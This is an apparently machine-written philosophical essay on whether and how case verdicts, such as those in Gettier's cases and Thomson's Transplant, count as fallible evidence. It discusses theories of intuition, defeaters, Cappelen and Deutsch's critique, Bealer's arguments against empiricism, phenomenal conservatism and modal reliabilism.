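# Case Verdicts as Fallible Evidence in Philosophy: How to Admit, Screen, Weigh and Discount Them

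## What a case verdict is and what it means to use one as evidence

A case verdict is a judgement about one described situation, such as whether a person in it knows something or may act in a certain way. In the method of cases, philosophers test a general theory by describing a real or invented situation, judging what is true in it, and comparing that verdict with what the theory implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) describes the method's use in debates over causation, free will, personal identity, the mind and right action. Philosophers use verdicts in these debates roughly as scientists use observations, though some philosophers reject this description. Unlike observations, verdicts mostly come from reflection, and some of them are false. So anyone who argues from a verdict has to decide what sort of thing it is and how much weight to give it.

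### Two cases and the argument built on them

In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer defended versions of an old account of knowledge, on which a person S knows a proposition P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. Gettier (1963) argued in the three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that these conditions are not enough. He assumed first that one can be justified in believing something false, and second that if S is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q for that reason, then S is justified in believing Q.

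Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he is unaware that he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and by the second assumption he is justified in believing it. Yet Gettier thought it clear that Smith does not know it. His reason was that the coins in Smith's own pocket make the belief true, while Smith bases it on the coins in Jones's pocket, wrongly expecting Jones to get the job. A companion case works the same way. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, picks a city at random, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving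 a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

The other case comes from ethics. Act utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if and only if it maximizes well-being. Critics raise the Transplant case against it. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) describes a surgeon so skilled that the organs she transplants always take. She has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he refuses. Everyone Thomson had asked about the case said that the surgeon may not cut him up anyway.

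As the story is told, a utilitarian can easily condemn the operation, since a murderous surgeon might frighten patients away from hospitals and do more harm than good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their results) therefore stipulates that the five will recover fully, the source of the organs will stay secret, nobody will catch the surgeon, and the surgeon has very good reason to believe all this. Act utilitarianism then seems to imply that operating is permissible, and even that refusing would be wrong.

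Both arguments have the same form:

1. The theory implies that X holds in the described situation.
2. The verdict is that X does not hold there.
3. So the theory loses support.

A single case can count this heavily against the theories because they claim to cover every possible situation. The job applicants need not have existed, as long as they could have. If line 2 were certain, line 3 could be the stronger claim that the theory is false. But a verdict is fallible, and the conclusion can be no more certain than the verdict.

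This form of argument doesn't favour one side in ethics. Thomson used it against the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die, which many opponents of utilitarianism would find appealing. The principle explains why the surgeon must not operate. But suppose a bystander sees a runaway trolley heading for five workmen and can turn a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Turning the switch would kill one and doing nothing would let five die, so the principle implies that the bystander must not turn it. Thomson's verdict was that the bystander may turn it, so she gave up the principle.

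Line 2 has a problem that Timothy Williamson pointed out and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* sets out in symbols. Gettier's text leaves open whether a trustworthy secretary has also told Smith, correctly, that whoever gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. In that version Smith may well know this, so it is not true that everyone who could fit the description has a justified true belief without knowledge. Williamson weakened the claim to one about what would be the case if someone were in Smith's position. The argument then depends on how the world happens to be, since a real person who fitted the text and had the extra evidence would make it fail. Anna-Sara Malmgren proposed a still weaker claim, that it is possible for someone to fit the text and have a justified true belief without knowledge. That possibility is enough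 to contradict the theory.

Malmgren's version seems sufficient to refute the theory, whether or not it accurately reports what readers of Gettier have in mind. Readers fill in details that a case leaves out and judge the resulting situation, so two people who seem to disagree may be judging different situations. The stipulations in Transplant help by making these details explicit, but they also make the case stranger.

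### What the argument leaves open

If the theory really implies X and the verdict really is that X is false, one can reject or amend the theory, or reject the verdict.

Some utilitarians reject the verdict on Transplant. They hold that the surgeon should operate in the circumstances stipulated, which they point out are far from those of any real hospital. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most prefer to amend their theory. One amendment counts a killing as worse than other deaths, so that the world in which the surgeon kills one person may be worse than the world in which five die of organ failure. Critics then changed the case so that the five need organs because would-be murderers attacked them. If the surgeon refuses to operate, there will be five killings instead of one. The next amendment made value relative to the agent, so that the surgeon may give special weight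 to killings she herself commits. Critics changed the case again so that the surgeon herself wounded the five. Many people find their verdict less clear in this version, though Thomson, who discussed a surgeon who had poisoned his own patients to inherit from them, thought it plain that he must not operate.

A different amendment applies the test to rules instead of acts, so that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule that let doctors harvest organs from unwilling patients would do badly, because doctors make mistakes and patients would stay away. Other consequentialists reply that it is odd to condemn this surgeon, who by stipulation is not mistaken, for the mistakes of others. The amended theory yields the popular verdict but has to answer this new objection. Since the popular verdict prompted these revisions, it matters what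 kind of support the verdict provides.

### What an intuition is

Many case verdicts are based on an intuition, in which a proposition seems true to someone who has not consciously inferred it. Philosophers disagree about what this state is. The main accounts identify it with a belief, an inclination to believe, or a distinctive kind of seeming.

David Lewis held the simplest view, that our intuitions are "simply opinions", as are our theories. An intuition that the surgeon may not operate is then just the belief that she may not, perhaps with the proviso that the believer did not consciously infer it. The view doesn't posit a special mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can have either an intuition or a belief without the other. Someone who has identified the false premise in a paradox often finds that it still seems true, even though they no longer believe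 it. Beliefs without intuitions are even more common. I may believe that I am hungry, or believe a theorem because it is in a textbook, without having an intuition about either.

Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are tendencies that incline us towards a belief without making us accept it. This allows for intuition without belief, but it also counts dispositions that are not intuitions. For example, someone may be disposed to believe that there is a dog behind him if he turns round and looks, but this is not an intuition about dogs. Ernest Sosa tightened the account by requiring that the disposition rest only on understanding the proposition. But people keep their dispositions even when they are not exercising them. A driver in heavy traffic is still disposed to accept some principle of logic on understanding it, yet it is odd to say that the driver has an intuition about it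 at that moment.

Bealer (1996), in *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, took intuition to be a distinct kind of conscious episode, an intellectual seeming. His example is one of De Morgan's laws, such as the law that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A or not B". It may at first seem neither true nor false, then suddenly seem true after a moment's thought. He distinguished such episodes from guesses, hunches and the physical intuition that a house will fall if someone digs away the ground beneath it. The house could conceivably stay up, but the logical law seems necessarily true. He also thought intuitions were harder to change than beliefs, since pressure or authority may weaken a person's confidence in a claim without making it less intuitive.

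Williamson looked for these seemings in himself and reported finding only a conscious inclination to believe. Edouard Machery, in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* on The Brains Blog, uses "exceptionalist" for any view on which cases elicit something other than an everyday judgement. Introspection is a poor way to settle whether they do, because each side can accuse the other of introspecting badly.

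The choice makes a difference in argument. A utilitarian may come to believe that the surgeon should operate but still feel the pull of the opposite answer. If intuitions are beliefs, she no longer has a contrary intuition, and she has lost whatever evidence it gave her. If they are inclinations or seemings, she still has the intuition and needs to explain why she overrides it. This seems to be a strong objection to the belief view, because people do find themselves in her position, and saying that they have no contrary intuition leaves something out.

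### Having an intuition and what it is an intuition of

The word "intuition", like "judgement" and "assertion", is ambiguous in a further way. A course handout on Bealer, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)* (2007), distinguishes the state of having an intuition, the act of having it, and its content, the proposition that seems true. For questions of evidence, the important distinction is between the content and the having of it, whether the having counts as a state or an act. "Smith does not know" is a proposition about Smith, whereas "It seems to me that Smith does not know" is a proposition about me.

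Gettier argues from the proposition about Smith. His premises mention what Smith believes, but none of them is about what anyone finds intuitive. Thomson also reports what everybody she asked had answered, which is a fact about respondents. Psychological evidence alone leaves it unclear why facts about minds should bear on what knowledge is or what surgeons may do, while the proposition about Smith alone leaves it unclear what entitles anyone to assert it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that having the intuition gives a person some justification for accepting its content, which then serves as a premise against the theory. This seems the best way to combine the two kinds of evidence. A critic can still argue that the content is false, or that having the intuition was never much reason to accept it.

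How much reason it is will vary. Nevin Climenhaga, in IAI's *When are intuitions a good guide to reality?*, compares intuitions with testimony and visual experience, which also come in better and worse grades, and proposes asking how much likelier one would be to have the intuition if its content were true. In the language of probability, one multiplies the odds one gave the proposition beforehand by this ratio:

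odds after = odds before × P(intuition, if the content is true) / P(intuition, if the content is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts at odds of 1 to 1 on whether the operation in Transplant is wrong, and thinks she is four times as likely to judge it wrong if it is wrong as if it is not. If she then judges it wrong, her odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. These figures express her own uncertainty. They are hard to read as a forecast of how she would judge the case if morality were different, because philosophers usually think basic moral truths are necessary, and it is unclear what would follow if a necessary truth were false.

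### How a verdict loses its support

Evidence of this kind is defeasible, which means it supports a claim unless something outweighs or undermines it. Such a consideration is called a defeater, and there are two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the source in this case, and it leaves open whether the claim is true. For example, a wall's looking red to me is evidence that it is red. If a reliable friend tells me it is white, that rebuts my evidence. If I learn that a red lamp is shining on it, that undercuts my evidence, because the wall would look red in that light whatever its colour.

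Both sorts appear in the dispute over Transplant. A powerful independent argument that one must always save the greater number would rebut the verdict. The suggestion that our moral reactions evolved for normal situations, and so can't be trusted in one this contrived, would undercut it. In the numerical example, an independent argument favouring operating by 8 to 1 would bring the odds from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 2. The undercutter instead challenges the ratio of four. If she would have had the same reaction whether or not operating was wrong, the ratio is one and her odds return to where they started. Thomas Nagel has undercutters in mind in *Types of Intuition* (London Review of Books), where he treats moral intuitions as prima facie evidence that certain causal explanations, if correct, would undermine.

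An intuition can persist after it has been defeated. According to the naive comprehension axiom of set theory, for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it, such as the set of red things or the set of prime numbers. The axiom leads to a contradiction, though it seems plausible. Let R be the set of all things that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it meets this condition, so it is not a member of itself. If R is not a member of itself, it also meets the condition, so it is a member of itself. Bealer knows this and does not believe the axiom, but reports that it still seems true to him.

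He draws a comparison with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in arrowheads pointing opposite ways and one looks longer than the other. Someone who has measured the lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. The ethicist Shelly Kagan has suggested that some moral intuitions may likewise be illusions that persist after theory has corrected them. If so, the fact that people still feel the surgeon must not operate is little evidence about whether she may.

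The parallel is limited because a ruler provides an independent check on the eye, while the short logical argument against naive comprehension relies on principles that we also find plausible because they seem true. Strictly, the contradiction shows only that at least one intuition in the collection is mistaken, and we need further argument to conclude that we should drop the axiom. The axiom is also a general principle, so its failure does not directly show that any verdict about a particular case is wrong.

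### Three claims about error

Critics of intuition sometimes move too quickly between three claims that need different evidence: that an intuition can be wrong, that this one is wrong, and that the source is unreliable. Naive comprehension is enough to show that intuitions can be wrong, and Bealer, one of their firmest defenders, says so. But that is no particular reason to doubt the verdict on Smith, just as the existence of optical illusions is no particular reason for someone to doubt that there is a table in front of her. Showing that this verdict is wrong requires evidence that bears on Smith's case.

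A source is reliable if it yields truths more often than falsehoods in the conditions where it is used, so showing that intuition is unreliable takes a good number of intuitions that we have reason to think false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a handful of paradoxes is not enough, since most of a person's intuitions do not conflict with one another. It may still be possible to show that a narrower class is unreliable, such as intuitions about infinite collections or very unusual emergencies. If intuitions about such emergencies were unreliable, a verdict on Transplant could lose its force even if no one had shown it false.

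A reliable source can still give false verdicts. If a source is right nine times in ten and its errors are independent, the chance that twenty of its verdicts are all true is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent. A theory that agreed with all twenty would very probably agree with at least one mistake, and we could not tell from the source's reliability alone which verdicts were mistaken.

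## Whether to admit case verdicts as evidence at all

Anyone who uses Transplant against act utilitarianism has to decide first whether the verdict that the surgeon may not operate is evidence at all. Radical empiricists say it isn't, because they think only experience and observation are evidence. Other philosophers claim that, in practice, philosophers don't rest their arguments on intuitions. If they are right, much of the worry about whether intuitions deserve trust is misplaced, so it makes sense to begin with their claim.

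### What philosophers do with cases

Nevin Climenhaga (Oxford University Press, 2019) defends the received view that philosophers treat intuitions as evidence, and names Timothy Williamson, Herman Cappelen, Max Deutsch and Jonathan Ichikawa among its critics. These critics hold that when a philosopher argues from a case, her evidence is a fact about the case, such as that an act was wrong, and not her intuition about it. Williamson and Deutsch worry that citing the intuition helps sceptics.

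Cappelen rejects what he calls Centrality, the thesis that contemporary analytic philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence for their theories. As Boghossian points out in *Philosophy Without Intuitions?*, Cappelen neither denies that there are intuitions nor tells philosophers to stop relying on them. Cappelen examined how philosophers use the word "intuitive" and concluded that it does not refer to a source of evidence. He and Deutsch also examined influential discussions of cases and reported that the philosophers argue for their verdicts. Herok's doctoral thesis on ethics, *Biting the bullet* (2023), reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument and infers that experimental philosophy, which surveys people's reactions to philosophers' cases, is largely pointless.

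Gettier's paper shows how hard this is to settle by reading. Gettier wrote that it is "equally clear" that Smith does not know, then gave a reason, which concerns whose coins make the belief true. Deutsch's side treats this reason as an argument. Ethan Landes has replied that "equally clear" adds a second support, the obviousness of the verdict. His reading relies heavily on two words, which can express confidence in a single reason, as when someone says that a shop is clearly shut because the lights are off.

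Other replies, which Joel Pust collects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are better. John Bengson argues that much of the writing Cappelen and Deutsch discuss does contain language that plausibly refers to intuitions, and that a philosopher can argue for a verdict and still take the intuition to support it. Conte proposes that the verdict often supports the reason given for it, rather than the reverse. On this account, philosophers start from the verdict that Smith does not know, look for the best explanation of it, and accept a theory because it supplies one. A detective similarly reasons from footprints to a burglar, though the burglar explains the footprints.

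One way to test Conte's proposal is to see whether a verdict weakens when the reason given for it is challenged. Since 1963 philosophers have offered rival accounts of why Smith does not know: he reasoned from a false belief, he was right by luck, or the facts did not cause his belief in the right way. Critics found problems with each account, but very few concluded that Smith knows after all. If the verdict had rested on one of these reasons, it should have weakened when that reason was challenged, so this favours Conte, at least for Gettier's case.

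Thomson's work on trolleys is less clear. In 2008 she withdrew her 1985 verdict that a bystander may turn the trolley. Alexander Friedman had persuaded her that the search for a satisfactory account of why turning it is permissible had failed because no such account exists. Deutsch's side can say that she judged the verdict by the reasons for it. But she also found it intuitively plausible that duties not to harm outweigh duties to help, so their opponents can say that one intuition defeated another. I think her change of mind is also what we would expect if she had treated the verdict as fallible evidence all along, because a long, unsuccessful search for an explanation is some reason to doubt that there is anything to explain.

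Climenhaga looks at philosophers' habits instead of their wording. They tend to believe what they find intuitive. When an intuition conflicts with their theory, they try to explain why people have it although it is false. And they reject a theory more confidently when the counterexamples to it are varied. The last habit makes good sense if counterexamples are fallible, since a single certain one would be enough. If three verdicts each have a 1 in 5 chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 125. If the three are variants of one story and an error in one is an error in all, the chance stays at 1 in 5. Still, this shows only that philosophers treat their premises as fallible, since someone who supported each verdict with a fallible argument would want varied cases too.

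Long lists of famous cases also prove less than people suppose, because cases have several uses, which Cohnitz distinguishes in *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy*. Plato's cave is an analogy. A physics teacher who asks what would happen to the earth if the sun suddenly exploded is illustrating a difference between two theories, since the earth would leave its orbit at once on Newton's theory and about eight minutes later on Einstein's. Neither example uses anyone's intuition as evidence. Cohnitz thinks a case could be used that way only when it serves as a counterexample, and that even then other readings are available. Transplant is a counterexample, so whether it relies on intuition as evidence is open to dispute.

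Ramsey (2019), in *Intuitions as Evidence Facilitators*, agrees with the critics that intuitive judgements, as psychological states, are not the evidence in most famous thought experiments. But he thinks philosophers depend on them heavily, because something else can serve as evidence only with their help. A thermometer is a rough comparison. The height of the mercury is evidence of the temperature, but I have to see it to use that evidence. If my eyesight is bad, I have reason to doubt my reading. So as far as I can tell, the reliability of intuition still matters on Ramsey's view.

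Suppose, however, that Deutsch is right about every text. A critic of utilitarianism then argues that the surgeon may not operate because the young man has a right not to be killed and has refused to give it up. If asked why we should accept that he has this right, even when five lives depend on overriding it, she can give a further argument, but at some point she will stop at a premise that she expects her readers to share. Herok thinks that philosophers do no more than start from such common ground, which readers may accept for any reason or for none. That may describe the practice well, but a person deciding what to believe needs to know whether she is entitled to the premise, and its popularity doesn't settle that. Cappelen himself distinguishes what justifies the verdict in a thought experiment from what its author took to justify it. His thesis is about how philosophers work, and it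 leaves open what justifies the verdict.

### Verdicts that philosophers throw out

Herok's main argument, which develops one by Bernard Molyneux, is that philosophers reach such counterintuitive conclusions because they don't use intuitions as evidence and so can drop them whenever they please. David Lewis, for example, argued that every possible world is as real as our own, Peter Unger that there are no rocks or chairs, and Kant that it would be wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is.

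But evidence can be outweighed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an argument alone would justify odds of 20 to 1 in favour of some strange conclusion. A contrary intuition with a likelihood ratio of four, as in the Transplant example, reduces them to 5 to 1. Someone who accepts the conclusion has overruled the intuition, but it has still cut her confidence from about 95 per cent to about 83. So when philosophers reject an intuition, it doesn't follow that they give it no weight as evidence. Herok accepts that an intuition can in principle be both evidence and rejected, and he considers eight ways of combining the two. He then checks whether rejected intuitions are given any weight in three works of ethics.

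John Taurek's 1977 article on whether numbers count suits him best. Taurek imagines having a drug that will save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. He argues that he may give it to the one, David, simply because he knows and likes him. If David owned the drug, he would do nothing wrong by keeping it for himself, and what is permissible for David is permissible for another owner. This argument rests on the idea that a death is bad because it is bad for somebody, and nobody suffers the five deaths as a larger combined loss. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin. He acknowledges that many people find it obvious that one should save the five, but argues against it without saying how much that impression counts or why it should count for little.

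If Taurek is right that five deaths are not worse than one, the utilitarian case for operating in Transplant fails. Oddly, a reader could then use the same premise to support the popular verdict about the surgeon and reject the popular verdict about the drug.

David Benatar's book against procreation is harder for Herok to explain. Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm. He relies on an asymmetry: the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. He defends the asymmetry on the ground that it best explains four widely accepted judgements, among them that we have a duty not to create people who would suffer but no duty to create people who would be happy. This is the pattern Conte describes, in which judgements are data and a principle explains them. Several critics answered in the same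 terms. Elizabeth Harman, for instance, replied that the four judgements follow just as well if positive duties are weaker than negative ones. Herok objects that Benatar, though he calls the judgements widely accepted, denies that this makes them true. That shows that Benatar does not argue from popularity, but it leaves open why he thinks the judgements can support the asymmetry. Benatar also replies at length to the complaint that his conclusion is counterintuitive. He says that this cannot be decisive by itself, and he attributes our fondness for procreation to evolution, because people without it leave fewer descendants. These remarks suggest that he thinks the intuition counts for something until he has explained it away. Herok thinks the evolutionary explanation is there to help persuade readers and that the argument does not need it.

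Michael Tooley's 1972 defence of infanticide accepted one case verdict as evidence and rejected another. Tooley argued that an organism has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences. He argued that infants lack this concept, and so rejected the usual verdict on killing them. In the first version of his principle, the right depended on a desire to go on living. But he noticed that a psychiatrist who killed a temporarily depressed patient because the patient said he wished he were dead would violate the patient's right to life, so he changed the principle to allow exceptions for such cases.

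Herok replies that nobody in the debate defends the verdict on the patient by calling it intuitive. David Boonin and Don Marquis both accept it, disagree about why it is true, and never mention how it strikes people. But we would expect the same if they treated the verdict as a datum that any theory of the right to life has to explain. Most of Tooley's critics did attack his premises. L. W. Sumner objected that he merely assumed the link between rights and desires. Yet Sumner also remarked that if intuitions have any weight at all, those about infanticide are hard to discount. Herok takes the "if" as a sign that Sumner could not bring himself to use the objection. But Sumner may equally have thought the objection had some force and not wanted to rest everything on it.

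So of the three works, only Taurek's seems to ignore an intuition altogether. Famous counterintuitive conclusions are also a poor sample of philosophy, since articles that defend widely accepted views rarely become famous. Even a better sample could show only how philosophers behave, and if they do ignore verdicts, they may be ignoring evidence.

### Bealer against the empiricist

Radical empiricists say that philosophers who ignore verdicts are right to do so. Bealer tries to show that nobody can consistently defend this position. Our ordinary way of justifying beliefs and theories, which he calls the standard justificatory procedure, counts experience, observation and testimony as evidence. He argues that it also counts intuitions, especially those about particular cases. In one of his examples, a traveller drives past what look like herds of sheep and believes that there is a sheep in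 the pasture. The animals he sees are white poodles, but a sheep happens to be hidden among them. The traveller has a justified true belief, but it seems obvious that he doesn't know there is a sheep there. People who follow the standard procedure treat this intuition as good evidence against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. They then build theories that fit their intuitions, test them against further cases, and repeat until the theories stop changing.

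Bealer then imagines visualists, who accept only visual experience as evidence and reject touch, hearing and smell. We would not think this justified, and he asks how rejecting intuition is any different. The empiricist could answer that her theory, built from experience alone, implies that her method is justified, but a visualist's theory might imply the same about his. So Bealer thinks she must work within the standard procedure and use its own ways of excluding bad sources.

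One way to decide whether to admit a source of evidence is to check whether its results agree with one another, whether other people get the same results, and whether experience contradicts them. Tea leaves and tarot cards fail these checks, and Bealer thinks that intuitions about cases pass. But his main reason for thinking that experience doesn't contradict intuitions is that observation seldom bears on what they are about, which makes that check easy to pass. And the agreement between people that impresses him is about elementary logical, mathematical, conceptual and modal (about what is possible or necessary) matters. Verdicts about surgeons and secret organ transplants are not among these, so we need separate evidence that people agree on them.

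The other way is to leave out the suspect source, build the best theory one can from the remaining sources, and see whether that theory counts the suspect source as reliable. This method works against a political authority whose pronouncements people have accepted uncritically, but it does not entitle a visualist to reject touch. According to Bealer, this is because a political authority is intuitively a less basic source of evidence than experience, while sight and touch are equally basic. He considers intuition as basic as experience, and concludes that the empiricist cannot use this method against it either. That leaves her in a dilemma. If she defends excluding intuition with theories that rest partly on intuition, she relies on theories she considers unjustified. If she uses theories built without intuition, she assumes the soundness of the method in dispute.

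Bealer also has a more direct argument, which Casullo, in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. Empiricists hold that a person's evidence consists only of her experiences and observations.
2. They use their own intuitions as evidence when they decide what counts as an experience, an observation, a theory or an explanation.
3. So they do not follow their own principle.

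An empiricist might say that intuitions merely guide her in framing the theory. Bealer answers that if they are unreliable guides, the theory will contain their errors, and if they are reliable, she should also trust her intuition that intuitions are evidence.

Casullo finds gaps in both arguments. Many empiricists have no intuition that intuitions are evidence, and find the idea mysterious. More basically, Bealer is defending evidence that does not come from experience, so to undermine the empiricist's position he has to show that her classifications draw on such evidence. He relies on the feeling that certain propositions must be true, but we cannot tell from how an intuition feels what produced it. If years of experience trained her to recognise an observation, she can rely on that training and remain an empiricist.

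I think this objection succeeds against Bealer but doesn't help anyone who wants to exclude case verdicts. Whether a verdict ultimately comes from experience matters a great deal to rationalists and empiricists, but much less to someone deciding whether to use Transplant. An empiricist who counts her trained, immediate judgement about observations as evidence has already admitted the kind of state she wanted to exclude, so she would need a further reason to reject a trained, immediate judgement about killing.

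Casullo's other objection is more damaging. If the political authority's followers also have the intuition that its pronouncements are as basic as sense experience, Bealer's test can no longer rule the authority out, and the followers and their opponents reach a stalemate. Bealer rejected the empiricist's self-approving theory because a visualist could produce one too, but his own defence has the same weakness. Passing his tests therefore does not show that intuition is a good source of evidence. His argument is still a problem for someone who dismisses the verdict on Transplant because only observation is evidence, since nobody has observed that only observation is evidence.

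### What a sceptic may rely on

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pust calls the general rule behind this the non-self-undermining constraint. A sceptic about certain intuitions needs one premise about what justified belief requires and another that beliefs based on those intuitions don't meet the requirement. Under the constraint, she must not support these premises with the intuitions she condemns, and she must have no good reason to think that her belief in the premises fails her own requirement. If she breaks the rule, she cannot reasonably come to believe her conclusion on the basis of the argument, though the argument could still be sound.

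Suppose a sceptic argues that people may not rely on a source they have good reason to think unreliable, and that we have good reason to think intuition unreliable. A simpler version of the first premise required that the source actually be reliable. Many philosophers gave it up because of a case in which a demon deceives people whose experiences are exactly like ours. These people seem just as justified in their beliefs as we are, although their senses are unreliable. So the sceptic's premise owes its present form to a case verdict, and whatever else she says for it will probably appeal to intuitions about justification. She therefore undermines her own premise if she condemns all intuitions, or even just those about justification or about what one ought to do or believe.

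The constraint does not protect a narrower class of verdicts. Someone who distrusts our moral reactions to a case as contrived as Transplant needs a view about when to distrust a source, and some psychology or history, neither of which depends on verdicts about surgeons. The constraint even allows a sceptic to doubt all moral verdicts at once, as long as she keeps her intuitions about evidence. She then has to show that moral verdicts are false at least as often as they are true. That is hard without relying on some moral judgements, though she can point out that when two people's verdicts contradict each other, at least one is false.

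A determined sceptic can still say that she accepts intuitions only for the sake of argument, and that they lead to their own rejection. Pust answers that she still needs to justify the rules of inference she uses, and that if her argument worked, she would probably be left with no justified position of her own, not even her respect for empirical science. This is a good reason not to join her, but it doesn't help the defender of intuitions much, because a practice that led to its own rejection would be in trouble even if its critic had nothing better to offer.

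### Seemings as a default

If nobody can reject all intuitions without relying on some, one might accept them until there is reason to doubt them. Michael Huemer defends this kind of dogmatism about seemings under the name phenomenal conservatism. He holds that if a proposition seems true to a person, she thereby has some justification for believing it, unless she has a defeater. Elijah Chudnoff gives intuition a similar role by comparing it closely with perception. When I see a screen in front of me, the experience justifies my belief that there is one, and I don't first have to prove that my eyes work. Chudnoff thinks an intuition can justify a belief in the same way, by how it presents the proposition to the person who has it. On either view, someone to whom it seems that the surgeon may not operate has a reason to believe it, and the utilitarian has to outweigh or undermine that reason.

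The main attraction of admitting case verdicts without first establishing that they are reliable is that requiring this for every source looks unworkable. If nobody may rely on a source until she has independent evidence that it is reliable, that evidence must come from another source, which needs checking in turn, and so on. This requirement would rule out perception and memory along with intuition. Robert Cummins's demand for an independent check on intuition faces this difficulty if he means it to apply to every source.

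Critics say that the defence of dogmatism, the view that seemings justify beliefs, is circular. Its defenders cite cases such as the victims of the demon, who seem justified although their senses deceive them. That case verdict is itself a seeming, so they are using a seeming to show that seemings justify. Huemer argues that people who reject his principle do so because it seems false to them, which by their own standards gives them no justification for rejecting it.

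The dogmatists' defence is circular because it uses a source to argue that the source is good, though it does not include its conclusion among its premises. Anyone who defends perception or memory ends up doing much the same, so the charge of circularity does not single out intuition. But it does show that the defence adds nothing to the case for seemings. A reader of tea leaves could consult the leaves about whether tea leaves are reliable, and the followers of Casullo's political authority could ask the authority about its own reliability. If a source would endorse itself whether or not it was reliable, its endorsement does not change the odds that it is. Similarly, Huemer's point may show that his opponents are inconsistent, but the principle they reject could still be false.

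Dogmatists can accept all this, because in their view a seeming justifies belief without any argument that it does. They do need a reason to prefer their default to others, and the regress provides a fairly good one. The regress supports giving a seeming some weight, but no particular amount, and very little would satisfy the principle.

The principle also admits seemings that one would rather keep out. Benatar mentions that people once found the wrongness of slavery highly implausible. On this view, a slaveholder to whom slavery seemed permissible had some justification for thinking so. Dogmatists can answer that he had many defeaters, including what enslaved people said and did. This is plausible for most slaveholders, but dogmatists have to say that any slaveholder who never came across a defeater was justified, though mistaken.

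## Verdicts as fallible insight into necessary truths: Bealer and BonJour

Someone who admits the verdict on Transplant as evidence still has to decide what it is evidence about. It might be evidence about her own moral outlook, or about how English speakers use the word "wrong". Rationalists such as George Bealer and Laurence BonJour think it can be evidence about wrongness itself, because they take it to be a fallible insight into a truth that could not have been otherwise. Bealer and BonJour disagree about whether a single verdict is supported on its own or through the theory that someone could build from many verdicts.

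People can be mistaken about necessary truths. The product of 17 and 24 could not have been anything but 408, yet people who multiply in their heads sometimes get it wrong. So a rationalist can hold that if the surgeon may not operate, no surgeon in exactly her situation could be permitted to, and still admit that anyone's judgement about the case may be mistaken.

### What the verdict claims

Bealer (2004), in *The Origins of Modal Error*, treats every test case as a claim that someone could be in a certain situation and fall under a certain concept. For Transplant, the claim is that a surgeon could be in the situation described and that operating there would be wrong. This relies on two intuitions, that the situation could arise and that the concept of wrongness applies to it. A utilitarian may therefore accept that the operation would be wrong as most people picture it, but deny that a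 surgeon could ever have the assurance of secrecy that the story gives her.

As with Gettier's job applicants, the case need only be possible. Bealer's *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* illustrates this with blindsight, in which people form accurate beliefs about objects in front of them without consciously seeing them. It took experiments to establish that blindsight occurs. But a philosopher who wants to know whether perception must involve consciousness needs to know only that blindsight is possible, and Bealer thinks intuition can show this.

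He also denies that such truths merely spell out definitions. His counterexamples include the claims that the same place cannot have two shades of colour at once, and that moral facts cannot differ unless some physical or psychological fact differs too. If he is right, a verdict about the surgeon can be a substantial claim about morality, although nobody reached it by observation.

### Why a lawlike link to truth is not enough

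Even if rejecting intuitions is self-defeating, as Bealer argues, that does not explain why they are evidence. Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, looks for the explanation in a link between intuition and truth. He requires an actual link to truth only of basic sources, whose status as evidence doesn't depend on other sources. He thinks there are two, intuition and conscious experience. Testimony is a derived source, which counts as evidence when a person's best overall theory treats it as reliable. Someone whose informants all lie to her undetectably therefore still has reason to believe what they tell her, because everything else she knows makes them look trustworthy.

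Bealer argues that a guess can be tied to the truth by a law of nature and still give no reason for belief. He imagines a creature that guesses whether certain very difficult mathematical propositions are true. Superior beings on a distant planet have proved them by ordinary reasoning, and as a matter of natural law they telepathically cause the creature to guess correctly every time. The creature has no idea that these beings exist, and nobody on its planet could ever prove the propositions or even check that they are consistent. Bealer thinks the creature would plainly have no reason to believe Fermat's Last Theorem simply because it had guessed that the theorem was true, and that adding an evolutionary history in which lucky guessers survived better makes no difference.

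He concludes that the link between a basic source and the truth must hold necessarily. He calls this view modal reliabilism. The link cannot be that every intuition is true, since the paradoxes rule that out, so Bealer looks for the weakest natural link that still excludes guessing. He settles on this:

A source is basic if and only if, in cognitive conditions of some suitably high quality, a theory built from the source's outputs would necessarily classify most of those outputs correctly as true or false.

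Cognitive conditions here include intelligence, memory and attentiveness. Bealer says "most" because he doesn't want to exclude paradoxes that no one could ever resolve.

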